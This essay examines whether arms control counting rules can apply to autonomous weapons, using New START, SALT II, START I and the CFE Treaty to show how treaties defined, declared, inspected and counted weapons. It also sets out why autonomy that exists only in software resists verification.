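# Can arms control counting rules apply to autonomous weapons defined by software?

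## What a counting rule does and why software makes it harder

A counting rule in an arms control treaty sets which objects count towards a numerical limit and how much each one counts for. New START capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) capped tanks, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons. Both treaties relied on counting objects that inspectors could examine in person. Autonomous weapons, which can find and attack a target without a human operator, may differ from ordinary armed drones only in their software, and researchers disagree about how far anyone could check for that difference.

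New START expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, 2026), and the CFE Treaty no longer operates. In November 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia left open whether it will be legally binding.

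### From a limit to a judgement

Governments accept limits on their own weapons for practical reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue of treaties by the research arm of the US Congress, lists transparency, easier military planning, limits on forces and protection against surprise. It also records the standing complaint that such treaties restrain adversaries too little and American forces too much. Limits make planning easier because a planner who trusts that a rival has no more than a known number of missiles can stop preparing for the worst case. That trust depends on four steps: negotiators define an item, each state declares how many it has, inspectors check a sample, and each government judges whether the other has kept to the limit.

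A workable definition relies on facts that the other side can measure. The *SALT II Treaty*, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, defined a launcher of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) as a land-based launcher of ballistic missiles with a range above 5,500 kilometres. A foreign observer can establish where a launcher sits and, by watching flight tests, roughly how far its missile goes. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, by contrast, limited each side to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on the last day of 2012 but contained no agreed definition of those warheads, so each government chose what to count in the number it declared. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* concludes that neither side had the means to confirm the other's figure.

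The declaration itself is a table of numbers. In the *Statement of Data on the Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), which accompanied SALT II, the United States declared 656 launchers of submarine missiles and 573 heavy bombers, three of them equipped for long-range cruise missiles. Later treaties turned this into data exchange, the regular declaration of numbers, types and locations. Under New START, the two sides kept a database and updated it every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington.

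States check a declaration from outside the other country with national technical means and inside it with on-site inspections. National technical means is the treaty term for a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors, which it would run with or without a treaty. In on-site inspections, foreign inspectors visit bases, factories or storage sites under agreed rules, but they never see everything. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes visits in which a team chose one missile at short notice and counted its re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back down through the atmosphere. The host could cover the re-entry vehicles as long as their number stayed evident.

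Each side had ten such visits a year. Suppose one missile in ten carries more warheads than its owner declared, and inspectors choose at random. They have a 90% chance of missing the cheating on a single visit and about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of missing it on all ten, which leaves a 65% chance of discovery within the year. If only one missile in a hundred is over its declared number, the chance of discovery drops to about 10%. Inspectors sampling on this scale therefore have a decent chance of catching large violations but would probably miss small ones.

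The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow set up no independent body to settle disputes (Podvig and Woolf, *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, 2019). Each government analysed the data and reached its own verdict on compliance, and a joint commission discussed the difficult cases. A verdict can rest on indirect evidence. In 1991 and 1992 both countries pledged to take nuclear weapons off their surface ships, with no inspections. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, regard the American withdrawal as certain but are much less confident about the Russian one, because outsiders can follow military planning and procurement in the United States but not in Russia.

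The chain can also break, as it did in 2023 when Russia suspended its part in New START and stopped providing data updates, notifications and access for inspectors, though it said it would respect the limits. The US State Department (2025) reported that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit during 2024. Morić and Korda (2025) note in *Inspections without Inspectors* that the department still had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. They take this as a sign that satellites and other remote sensors can detect a significant violation for years after inspections end, particularly one involving missile launchers or bombers, which are easier to monitor than warheads.

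### Why treaties count stand-ins

A missile's warhead is small and hidden under the nose cone, so treaties have relied heavily on counting platforms (the vehicles, aircraft, ships or launchers that carry or fire a weapon) and have often counted each one as carrying a fixed number of warheads. The platform is a proxy for striking power. A good proxy is visible, slow to change and closely tied to the capability the parties want to limit.

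Missile silos are among the easiest weapons to see. Morić and Korda estimate that digging one silo for an American Minuteman missile, 80 feet deep and 25 feet across, brought up some 40,000 cubic feet of earth. In 2021, non-governmental analysts used satellite images to disclose hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months. Submarines and bombers are assembled in a small number of well-known buildings. When similar platforms fell under different limits, negotiators sometimes required them to look different. SALT II required bombers that could carry nuclear cruise missiles to have "externally observable differences" from bombers that could not, so that a satellite could tell them apart.

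When the stand-in that a treaty counts changes slowly, the other side has time to respond to breakout, a rapid move from compliance to a force well above the limit. A new silo field takes long enough to build that somebody will notice, but a country can quickly deploy spare missiles or add warheads to missiles with empty places. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study of the first START treaty written for Congress during the negotiations, warned about missiles that would carry fewer warheads in service than in tests. Those missiles would be legal until their owner filled the empty places. The finished treaty let each side keep no more than 250 mobile missiles and 110 launchers for them outside the deployed force, which limited the room for breakout but did not eliminate it.

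Treaties have compromised most on how closely the thing they count matches the capability it stands for. The first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, limited the United States to 1,054 land-based ICBMs and the Soviet Union to 1,618. The Soviet Union was allowed about half again as many missiles, but according to an official history from the US Department of Defense, the Americans had more warheads, which the agreement did not limit. The number of launchers had become a weak guide to what they could do, because a single missile could by then carry several warheads and send each to a different target. In the 1979 declaration, 496 of the 656 American submarine launchers, about three-quarters, had such missiles.

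Negotiators sometimes deliberately chose counts that differed from what a weapon could carry. Under the START proposals of July 1990, each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles would count as ten warheads, although the United States could equip it for 20. Those 150 bombers could carry 3,000 cruise missiles but count as only 1,500 warheads. The Office of Technology Assessment expected rules like this to let the two sides deploy several thousand more warheads than the nominal limit of 6,000. A rule can be wrong about every bomber and still be useful, provided both sides know how large the error is and the error is limited.

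### One drone, three software states

A remotely operated weapon is an uncrewed weapon that attacks only when a human at a control station commands it. An autonomous weapon can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. Official definitions vary. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes the US Defense Department's, which covers any weapon that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets" without further operator input. The article's example is Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026. It detects and tracks drones and automatically aims a gun at them. Aiming is not quite the same as deciding to fire, so a treaty would have to specify which of the two makes a weapon autonomous.

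The Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made attack drone, could be classed as either autonomous or remotely operated. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) recounts the best-known dispute about it. A United Nations report of March 2021 alleged that a Kargu-2 had hunted down and attacked retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industries denied that anyone had used the drone this way, but acknowledged that Turkish platforms can field the technology. A photograph of the drone would not have settled the dispute because, as Kallenborn writes, an autonomous weapon may look just like a remotely operated one, and autonomy may be "just a setting".

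Suppose an inspector is examining a drone of this kind. Its autonomous attack software may be *enabled*, meaning on board and switched on, so that after launch the drone can search for a target and strike it with no further command. The software may be *disabled*, meaning on board but switched off, so that the drone attacks only on an operator's order until someone changes the setting. Or it may be *installable*, meaning not on board, although the drone's camera, processor and memory could run it after an update. The airframe, explosive charge and radio link are the same in all three cases. A drone whose hardware could not run the software falls outside the scheme. Kallenborn thinks the absence of a specialised AI chip would be a strong sign that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities, though the presence of one would prove little.

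A drone's airframe is still a visible object that a factory has to build, but it no longer shows which capability the weapon has. Counting airframes gives the number of drones that can attack, but almost no information about how many can attack on their own. Treating every armed drone as autonomous would close that gap, but it would also limit weapons operated by remote control. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) puts the number of countries with armed uncrewed aircraft at around 40, and many of them would presumably object to such a limit. There are also far more drones to count. The United States had 1,966 strategic missile launchers and bombers in 1990, while Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million drones of all kinds.

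Software is hard to count directly because it lacks the other two properties, being neither visible from outside nor slow to change. The Atlantic Council (2022) observed that military technologies using artificial intelligence are harder to quantify and monitor than ICBMs. Rakotoarimanga goes further and argues that verification "loses a stable object" when an update can change a system's function without changing its hardware. That argument is mainly about command systems, but it applies at least as well to drones.

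Arms control has faced a version of this difficulty before. Satellites could not see how many warheads a closed missile carried, so negotiators agreed on a number for each launcher or sent someone to look. But adding warheads took physical work on each missile, with equipment and crews that the other side might spot, while a single software file can update every drone in a fleet. Optimists and pessimists about a numerical limit probably disagree mainly about how much this difference matters. The answer depends on what an update can actually do to a weapon designed for remote control.

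A counting rule for autonomous weapons would have to meet three requirements. It would have to define autonomy tightly enough that two governments looking at the same drone would put it in the same category. It would also have to specify whether drones with their autonomy disabled count, because a state with 1,000 of them could be counted as having either no autonomous weapons or 1,000. Finally, inspectors would have to be able to verify the count, even though a drone's correct category may change the day after they leave.

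## How New START counted missiles, bombers and warheads

New START based nearly every number in its count on an object or event that the other side could observe. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed the treaty in Prague in April 2010. It took effect in February 2011 and gave the United States and Russia seven years to meet three limits.

| Limit | What it covered | How each item counted |
|---|---|---|
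| 700 | Deployed ICBMs, submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and heavy bombers | One each |
| 1,550 | Warheads for those missiles and bombers | Each re-entry vehicle actually on a missile; one warhead per bomber |
| 800 | Launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not | One each |

A launcher is a silo, a missile-carrying truck or a single tube in a submarine. Each country chose its own mix of missiles and bombers within the totals. In July 2009 the two presidents planned only two limits, one on missiles and bombers and one on warheads. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the official American commentary written for the Senate, negotiators added the limit of 800 to make breakout harder. Without it, either side could have kept any number of empty launchers and idle bombers ready to return to service. None of the three limits covered spare missiles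 or stored warheads.

### What counted, and when

New START counted a missile as deployed when it was in or on its launcher. If a crew removed a missile with three warheads from its silo for repair, both the missile and the silo became non-deployed. The owner's count toward the 700 limit fell by one and its count toward the 1,550 limit fell by three, but the silo still counted as one of the 800. The owner had five days to report the change. A nuclear-equipped bomber counted as non-deployed while it was at a repair or production facility.

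New weapons came under New START at moments that were hard to hide. A missile became subject to the treaty when it left the factory, a bomber when its airframe left the assembly building, a submarine's launch tubes when the submarine first entered the water, and a silo when workers first installed and closed its door. START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, covered silos earlier, either once builders had finished digging and pouring the concrete or a year after digging began, whichever came first.

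New START counted each re-entry vehicle on a deployed missile as one warhead. A re-entry vehicle with a conventional explosive counted the same as a nuclear one, so inspectors did not have to establish what was inside. Decoys and ballast did not count if they shared the missile with at least one nuclear re-entry vehicle, but inspectors could ask the host to demonstrate that these objects were not nuclear.

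That method would have counted zero warheads for bombers, because neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on them from day to day, even though they could collect bombs and cruise missiles from a store nearby. The negotiators therefore agreed to count each bomber as one warhead. The American commentary defends this low figure by arguing that bombers are slow and so poorly suited to a surprise first strike.

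Under this rule, a force could carry far more warheads than the treaty counted. For example, a country might have 30 missiles, each carrying two re-entry vehicles with room for a third, and ten bombers, each able to carry 20 cruise missiles, the most that SALT II had allowed on a B-52. New START would count 60 warheads for the missiles and ten for the bombers, or 70 in all. Fully loaded, the missiles could carry 90 and the bombers 200, or 290 in all. The bombers account for 190 of the 220 uncounted weapons, although they make up only a quarter of the force.

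New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* argued that the treaty might not reduce operational warheads at all, because the bomber rule left so many out of the count. It also pointed out that a country already near the bottom of the range set by the Moscow Treaty would have to remove only 150 weapons, a cut of less than nine percent. The criticism of the bomber rule is arithmetically correct, since a country with 50 bombers like those in the example could deliver 950 more weapons than its count implied. But each side knew exactly how many bombers the other had and roughly what each could carry, so this large undercount would not have surprised either of them.

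### What SALT II and START I had counted

SALT II, which the US Senate never approved, dealt with the same uncertainty by counting launchers instead of warheads. The *SALT II Treaty* allowed each side 1,200 launchers for missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). Satellites could not see inside a closed silo, but the United States and the Soviet Union could watch each other's flight tests. The treaty therefore used a type rule, under which every item of a type is counted as having any capability that one item of that type has shown. Once a country had tested one launcher with a MIRVed missile, all its launchers of that type counted as MIRV launchers, even those holding single-warhead missiles. The only exceptions were launchers reserved for testing and training.

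The rule worked only if observers could tell one type from another. At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, they could not, because silos for single-warhead missiles closely resembled silos for MIRVed ones. The treaty therefore counted every ICBM launcher in both areas as a MIRV launcher. It also required that observers be able to tell from the outside which kind of missile any newly built or substantially altered launcher held. The owner had to make the difference visible or accept the higher count.

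Flight tests also set a limit on how many warheads a missile could carry. The United States had tested its Minuteman III with seven re-entry vehicles but deployed it with no more than three, and in SALT II it agreed not to test or deploy it with more than three. Negotiators foresaw that a country could practise releasing more warheads than a missile carried, by having it perform the manoeuvres for releasing ten while releasing only three. SALT II counted such manoeuvres against the limit whether or not the missile released anything.

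Bombers needed a different test, because air forces use the same airframe for several jobs. An aircraft of a heavy bomber type was exempt from the limit only if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed it could not do a heavy bomber's work and that a satellite could verify. The Soviet Union agreed to give its 31 Myasishchev tankers such differences within six months of the treaty taking effect. This test was stricter than the one that separated existing bombers with long-range cruise missiles from those without, which required only an externally observable difference. Such a difference could show an aircraft's declared purpose without limiting what it could do.

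SALT II also applied the type rule to pilotless aircraft. If a country had tested or deployed one such vehicle to deliver a weapon, all vehicles of that type counted as weapon carriers. Unarmed vehicles fell outside the definition of a cruise missile only if their external design set them apart. Neither side could convert unarmed vehicles into cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres, or convert such missiles into unarmed vehicles.

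START I counted warheads by attribution. Under the treaty articles published by the US State Department, every deployed missile of an existing type counted as carrying the number of warheads agreed for that type. A new type normally counted as carrying the highest number of re-entry vehicles its owner had tested on it. Release manoeuvres counted towards that number even when the missile released nothing.

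For some new missiles, START I also set a minimum warhead count. The minimum was 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight (roughly, the payload it can send towards a target) divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on it, rounded down. For a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and re-entry vehicles of 100 kilograms, the result is 4.4, so it would count as at least four warheads even if its owner had tested it with one. The rule stopped a country from building a large missile, declaring a small load and keeping the spare capacity for later.

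The finished treaty kept the discount proposed in 1990 for the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, counting each as ten warheads. It counted each of the first 180 Soviet bombers with such missiles as eight. Each additional bomber of this kind counted as the full number of warheads its owner had equipped that type to carry. Other nuclear bombers counted as one warhead each.

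The count for the force of 30 missiles and ten bombers differs greatly between the treaties. In the table's example, the missile is a new type that its owner has tested with three re-entry vehicles, the 40 percent check gives no higher number, and the American bomber rule applies.

| Method | Missiles | Bombers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II: launchers and bombers | 30 | 10 | 40 items |
| START I: attributed warheads | 90 | 100 | 190 warheads |
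| New START: actual re-entry vehicles, one per bomber | 60 | 10 | 70 warheads |
| Full possible load | 90 | 200 | 290 warheads |

This makes comparisons of the treaties' warhead limits unreliable. The official fact sheet *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* describes the limit of 1,550 as 74% below START I's limit of 6,000. But counting this force under New START's rules instead of START I's would cut its total from 190 to 70, or by 63%, even if no weapons were removed.

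New START counted the re-entry vehicles actually on each missile, so a country could lower its count by removing warheads. START I attributed a number of warheads to each missile type and allowed reductions only under strict conditions. Each side could lower the attributed numbers for some types, by up to 1,250 warheads in total. To lower the number for the Minuteman III, the United States had to destroy the platform that held the re-entry vehicles on each missile and fit a new one. The same requirement applied to other types when the reduction was more than two warheads per missile. Neither side could keep ICBMs of the same type but different attributed numbers at one base. These rules made it slow and expensive to put the warheads back. New START dropped the requirement to replace platforms, so the declared number could change whenever a crew added or removed a re-entry vehicle, and the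 treaty relied on inspectors to check the declarations.

### Declarations, notifications and serial numbers

Verification began with a full declaration, which each side had to give the other within 45 days of the treaty taking effect. It listed numbers, types and locations, along with the dimensions of each missile type and the features that distinguished one version of a bomber from another.

Between the six-monthly updates, each side had to notify the other of most changes to the database within five days, through its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, a permanent office for such messages. Changes in the number of warheads on missiles were exempt and appeared only in the six-monthly update, so a warhead figure could be out of date for up to half a year without either side breaking the rules.

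Each side could use some of the other's notifications to decide where to point its satellites. A country had to give 48 hours' warning before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory, so that the other could watch it come out. It had to announce a conversion or elimination 30 days before work began. It also had to report when a heavy bomber spent more than 24 hours away from its base at certain locations, which helped the other side avoid mistaking a visiting aircraft for an undeclared one.

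Each missile and bomber carried a permanent serial number, which the treaty called a unique identifier. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* left the marking method and the size of the number to the owner. A missile's number went on its first stage, with copies on its canister or container. A deployed missile had another copy on or near its launcher, where an inspector could read it without taking the missile out. If the database listed a missile at one base and an inspector read its number at another, the discrepancy needed an explanation. The numbers also made it harder to show inspectors the same missile twice, though they gave no information about a missile's load.

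### What an inspector saw

Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, which checked deployed and non-deployed weapons at bases for ICBMs, submarines and bombers. The other eight were Type Two inspections, mostly at places such as storage sites, repair plants and test ranges, where teams counted non-deployed weapons or confirmed conversions and eliminations. Type Two teams could also visit facilities that a country had removed from its list, to check that it had not started using them again.

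The procedure for inspecting a missile was meant to give the host little time to rearrange anything. The inspecting country announced its team at least 32 hours before arrival without naming the base. The team leader normally named it within four hours of landing. Within an hour of the naming, the host had to stop any missile, mobile launcher or closed vehicle large enough to hold one from leaving the site, and crews could not open silo doors or start work on re-entry vehicles. The host had to bring the team of up to ten people to the base within 24 hours of the naming.

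At the base, an escort gave the inspectors written figures, including the number of re-entry vehicles on each deployed missile there. The inspectors chose a missile to check only after receiving these figures. The order mattered because the host had to commit to a number for every missile before it knew which one they would check.

Inspectors could use a satellite receiver to confirm that they were at the silo they had chosen. They watched its upper edge from within 50 metres, unless they agreed to a more distant spot with a clear view, and could confirm that no arriving vehicle or container carried re-entry vehicles. The host's crew could take the missile's front section to a closed room to prepare it out of the inspectors' sight, but the inspectors first searched the room for hidden re-entry vehicles and then watched or sealed its exits.

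Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to view the front section, with its re-entry vehicles covered, from no more than five metres away, and compared the number of covered shapes with the escort's written figure. Afterwards the team could search the room again to check that nobody had removed and hidden a re-entry vehicle. If the host had declared an object on the front section non-nuclear, the host could use a neutron detector to prove it. Inspectors could not take photographs, but if a question about an object or building remained unresolved, they could ask the host to photograph it, and each side kept a copy.

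The inspectors learned how many re-entry vehicles the missile carried but very little about their design, because the counting rule required only the number. At an air base, a team could choose three bombers and check them for nuclear weapons. It would normally find none, although each bomber still counted as one warhead toward the limit. The inspection confirmed the host's declaration of what was loaded, but the treaty set the number of warheads counted for each bomber.

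Supporters and opponents disagreed about whether this was an improvement on START I. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* counted twelve kinds of inspection and exhibition under the older treaty and objected that only two of START I's main verification provisions had survived relatively intact. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* argued, in effect, that the new inspections established more. Under START I, inspectors checked only that a missile carried no more warheads than the number attributed to its type, so a missile counted as carrying three would pass with one, two or three. Under New START, the number had to match the declaration for that particular missile. Both assessments can be right, because the newer treaty gave inspectors fewer tools but required them to verify a more exact number.

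The two countries used the system heavily while it lasted. By February 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, according to the State Department.

### The last declared numbers

Both sides came within the limits by the February 2018 deadline. The last full data exchange covered their forces as of 1 September 2022, and the State Department published the totals.

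| Category | Limit | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 659 | 540 |
| Counted warheads | 1,550 | 1,420 | 1,549 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers | 800 | 800 | 759 |

Russia was one warhead below its limit. The United States was exactly at the limit of 800 launchers and bombers, partly because it had converted weapons it wanted to keep for other uses. In May 2023 it published its figures for that March, which had barely changed: 662 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,419 warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers. Russia did not publish equivalent figures.

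### The dispute over converted weapons

New START let a country take a launcher or bomber out of the count without destroying it. The country had to make the launcher unable to fire missiles covered by the treaty, or the bomber unable to use nuclear weapons. The United States disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 Trident missile submarines, 56 tubes in all, by removing equipment needed to eject a missile and closing the tubes. It converted B-52H bombers, which also have a large conventional role, by removing the switch and connections that a crew needs to arm nuclear weapons.

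Russia refused to accept the result when the deadline arrived in February 2018. Its foreign ministry complained that the United States had reached the limits partly through conversions that Russia could not confirm. It later listed 56 Trident tubes, 41 B-52Hs and four missile silos that the United States had relabelled as training silos. Those 101 items would have brought the American total to 901, over the limit of 800. In Russia's view, the United States could restore the tubes and bombers too easily for them to be excluded from the count.

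Washington replied that it had followed the agreed procedures and that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible. The treaty documents give this reply considerable support. Inspectors could check that a country had not secretly converted a launcher back, but the American commentary notes that a country could do so openly if it counted the launcher again. A country could also use a new conversion method without the other side's consent, though it had to explain the method in the joint commission and demonstrate it if asked. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes the provisions for removing weapons from the count as far less demanding than those of START I.

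Russia had a good point about confirmation, though. The same provisions required a conversion method whose results the other side could confirm. When a country converted the first item of a type, it had to hold an exhibition to show the features that distinguished the converted version. Inspectors then looked for those features on later visits, and at bases with both converted and unconverted B-52Hs, they could examine up to two converted aircraft per inspection. They could see evidence that a bomber could not use nuclear weapons that day, but not how quickly a maintenance crew could put the missing parts back. The treaty set no minimum time for doing so.

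Negotiators could have closed this gap by requiring the owner to destroy a part that was slow to replace, as START I had done with the platforms of missiles from which warheads were removed. The United States would have lost some of the flexibility it wanted, or paid more to keep it. An attack drone with its autonomous software disabled poses a harder version of this problem, because the owner may be able to restore the capability without replacing any part.

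The two sides never settled the dispute, but it did not stop inspections, and both governments agreed in 2021 to extend the treaty for five years. Countries that agree on a rule and a right to inspect may still disagree about the count. In this case, the American total was either 800 or 901, depending on what counted as "incapable".

### Inspections stop and the treaty expires

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022, as the two governments discussed restarting them, Russia withdrew all its facilities from inspection, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States. It invoked a clause that allowed a country to exempt a facility temporarily in exceptional circumstances. The American commentary had given examples such as an air base supporting a military operation or a site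 damaged in a natural disaster, and had recorded an understanding that exemptions would be infrequent.

The halt in inspections mattered most for warhead numbers and the American conversions, because it removed the only direct check on both. SALT II had required that a bomber's functional differences be verifiable by satellite. New START also allowed differences visible only during an inspection, which gave designers more freedom but made verification depend on access. Once inspections ended, Russia had no agreed way to look at the parts that distinguished a converted B-52H from a nuclear one.

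When President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he cited American support for Ukraine. Russia did not withdraw from the treaty, which it could have done with three months' notice, and it continued to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. In response, it barred Russian inspectors and withheld its six-monthly data and, from June 2023, most of its notifications. Each country then had to rely on its own intelligence and the other's promise to keep to the limits.

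The treaty could be extended by at most five years, and the two governments agreed to the full five in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year after expiry if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two sides made no formal arrangement before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump then called for experts to work on a new and modernised treaty instead of extending the old one. A few days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did.

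Such promises preserve the limits but not the means of checking them. New START had also prohibited each country from interfering with the other's satellites and from concealing weapons in ways that would prevent the satellites from being used to verify compliance. Those prohibitions ended when the treaty expired, so either country may now hide a new launcher without violating it.

### Counting from orbit

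Satellites could do more of the verification work if the inspected country cooperated, an approach Morić and Korda call "cooperative technical means". The inspecting side would use its own satellites, as it does now, and the inspected country would make selected weapons visible at agreed times, for example by opening a silo door or moving a mobile launcher out of its shelter. Because no foreign inspectors would have to enter a base, governments that no longer want to admit them might accept the arrangement.

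The idea has precedents in START I and New START. START I required each side to display mobile launchers and bombers in the open when the other asked, up to seven times a year. New START had no such requests, but it used display to prove that a weapon had been eliminated. An owner could eliminate a bomber by cutting off a wing or the tail, or by cutting the fuselage in two. The cut had to be somewhere that was obviously not a joint, so that a crew could not bolt the pieces back together. The pieces then had to stay visible to satellites for 60 days, as did an eliminated silo. A former missile truck kept at a declared site needed a paint scheme that a satellite could distinguish from that of a working launcher.

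Launchers and bombers suit this method well, because they are large and the host can show them without revealing much. Warheads are harder to count this way. A re-entry vehicle is roughly half a metre across at its base, and the best widely sold satellite images show details of about 30 centimetres, so each vehicle would cover only about two pixels. Military satellites have sharper cameras, but the host would still have to uncover the front of the missile outdoors as a satellite passed, and the images would have to separate closely packed, covered shapes that an inspector used to examine from five metres. A treaty verified this way might have to go back to attributing a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile.

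Converted weapons would also push negotiators towards older rules. Satellites cannot detect a missing switch in a B-52H cockpit, so a country could remove a bomber from the count only by changing an external feature the bomber needed for nuclear missions. SALT II set a similar test in 1979, when neither side had inspectors on the other's bases.

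## How the CFE Treaty counted tanks, aircraft and helicopters

The CFE Treaty limited weapons that were far more numerous than long-range missiles and came in many versions, some of which shared a hull or airframe with equipment that nobody wanted to limit. Its negotiators therefore had to decide much more often than nuclear negotiators did when a physical change to a weapon should change how it counted. The 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the treaty in Paris in November 1990, and it entered into force two years later. It covered land from the Atlantic to the Urals, and its stated aims included removing the capability for surprise attack. In the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), the articles fill 17 pages and the protocols on how to apply them another 71.

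### Measurements and type lists

The treaty limited five categories of equipment.

| Category | Main test |
|---|---|
| Battle tank | Tracked and armoured, at least 16.5 tonnes unladen, with a gun of at least 75 mm that turns through 360 degrees |
| Armoured combat vehicle | Armoured and built to carry an infantry squad, or at least 6 tonnes unladen with a direct-fire gun of at least 75 mm |
| Artillery | Calibre of at least 100 mm, mainly for indirect fire |
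| Combat aircraft | Fixed or variable-geometry wings, armed and equipped to engage targets |
| Attack helicopter | Equipped to fire guided weapons, with an integrated fire control and aiming system |

Inspectors could check a gun's calibre with a tape measure, which the treaty allowed them to bring. Unladen weight excluded fuel, ammunition, removable reactive armour and the crew, so loading a vehicle differently did not change its weight under the treaty. The basic definition of a tank required tracks, but a wheeled vehicle that entered service later and met all the other tests would also count as one.

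The treaty set no numerical threshold for aircraft. The data sheet for a tank gave its gun calibre and unladen weight, but the sheet for a combat aircraft gave only the type and the owner's name for it. The treaty therefore relied heavily on lists of existing types. The list of tanks ran from the Soviet T-34 of the Second World War to the American M-1, and every model and version of a listed type counted. The same rule applied to combat aircraft, so a version that carried cameras or jamming equipment instead of bombs still counted. This was a type rule, like those in SALT II, but it was based on an agreed list instead of on what observers had seen in tests.

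Each state had to supply photographs of its equipment from the side, the front and above, with a gauge marked in half-metres next to the vehicle to show its size. One model of each type served as the exemplar. A version with no significant external difference from the exemplar needed no separate photographs, so two versions that differed only on the inside could share a set. When a new type entered service, its owner had to notify the other states and send data and photographs. The states then had to begin updating the lists within 60 days, in a joint committee that worked by consensus, so a single objection could hold up an entry. The general definitions still applied to equipment that was not on the lists.

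### Ceilings, storage and exemptions

The treaty set equal ceilings for two groups of states, NATO members and Warsaw Pact members, and let each group divide its total among its members. It also stopped any one country from holding much more than a third of the equipment allowed to both groups together.

| Category | Each group | Of which in active units | Any single state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 13,300 |
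| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 17,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | No separate limit | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | No separate limit | 1,500 |

The treaty also limited how much equipment each group could keep in particular areas. Three nested zones surrounded the old dividing line in Central Europe, and a fourth covered the northern and southern flanks. Each group could have up to 7,500 tanks in active units in the innermost zone and 4,700 on the flanks. These limits applied only to ground equipment, because aircraft can cross a zone in minutes.

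A tank in storage counted towards the limit of 20,000 but not towards the limit of 16,500 in active units. To count as stored, it had to be inside a fence at least 1.5 metres high with no more than three gates, at a site with no firing range. Except for small numbers taken out for maintenance, the owner had to give 42 days' notice before removing tanks and normally had to return them within another 42 days. No group of states could have more than 550 tanks out of storage under this procedure at one time. The notice period gave other states six weeks to react to a change in the tanks' legal status. New START, by contrast, set no minimum time for restoring a converted bomber.

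The negotiators also limited armoured bridge-laying vehicles, which carry no weapons, because an attacking army needs them to get its tanks across rivers. Each group could keep 740 of them in active units.

The treaty did not count some weapons that met its definitions. It exempted equipment that was still in manufacture, used only for research and development, held in a historical collection, awaiting disposal or export, or crossing the region in seven days or less. It also exempted armoured vehicles and multi-purpose attack helicopters that belonged to internal security forces.

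Several of these exemptions had limits. A country could exclude decommissioned equipment only up to 250 items or one percent of its holdings, whichever was greater. It also had to count any infantry fighting vehicles above 1,000 in its security forces. The research exemption had no fixed cap, but it applied only to equipment held in line with the country's normal practice. A country that reported unusually high numbers under this exemption in more than two successive years had to explain them if another country asked.

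### Vehicles that changed category

Armies also use troop carrier hulls for other vehicles, such as command posts, radio vehicles and repair vehicles. The treaty called these "look-alikes" and excluded them from its limits if they had no gun of 20 mm or more and could not carry an infantry squad. The list of look-alikes included a "propaganda" version of the OT-64 carrier. Since a look-alike was hard to tell from a troop carrier from the outside, its owner had to supply a photograph of the interior showing the difference. Inspectors could have its doors and hatches opened to look inside, but the host could cover sensitive equipment.

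A country could also convert the Soviet-designed MT-LB, a counted vehicle, into a look-alike. Workers removed the squad's seats from the left side and welded ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. The vehicle kept its engine, armour and tracks. A workshop could presumably have cut the welds and put the seats back fairly quickly, but an inspector looking through the hatch would have seen the change.

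Two-seat trainers were harder to classify because some could also be used in combat. The treaty let each country remove up to 550 of them from the count, but only seven Soviet-designed models qualified, and countries could not add others. To disarm a trainer, workers had to remove the fittings that held weapons, the panels for selecting and firing them, and all electronic warfare and reconnaissance systems. They also had to remove the associated wiring or, where that was impractical, cut sections out of it. They had to remove aiming equipment too, unless it was integral to the navigation and flight control systems. That exception shows how hard it was, even in 1990, to separate the equipment an aircraft needed for flight from the equipment it needed for combat.

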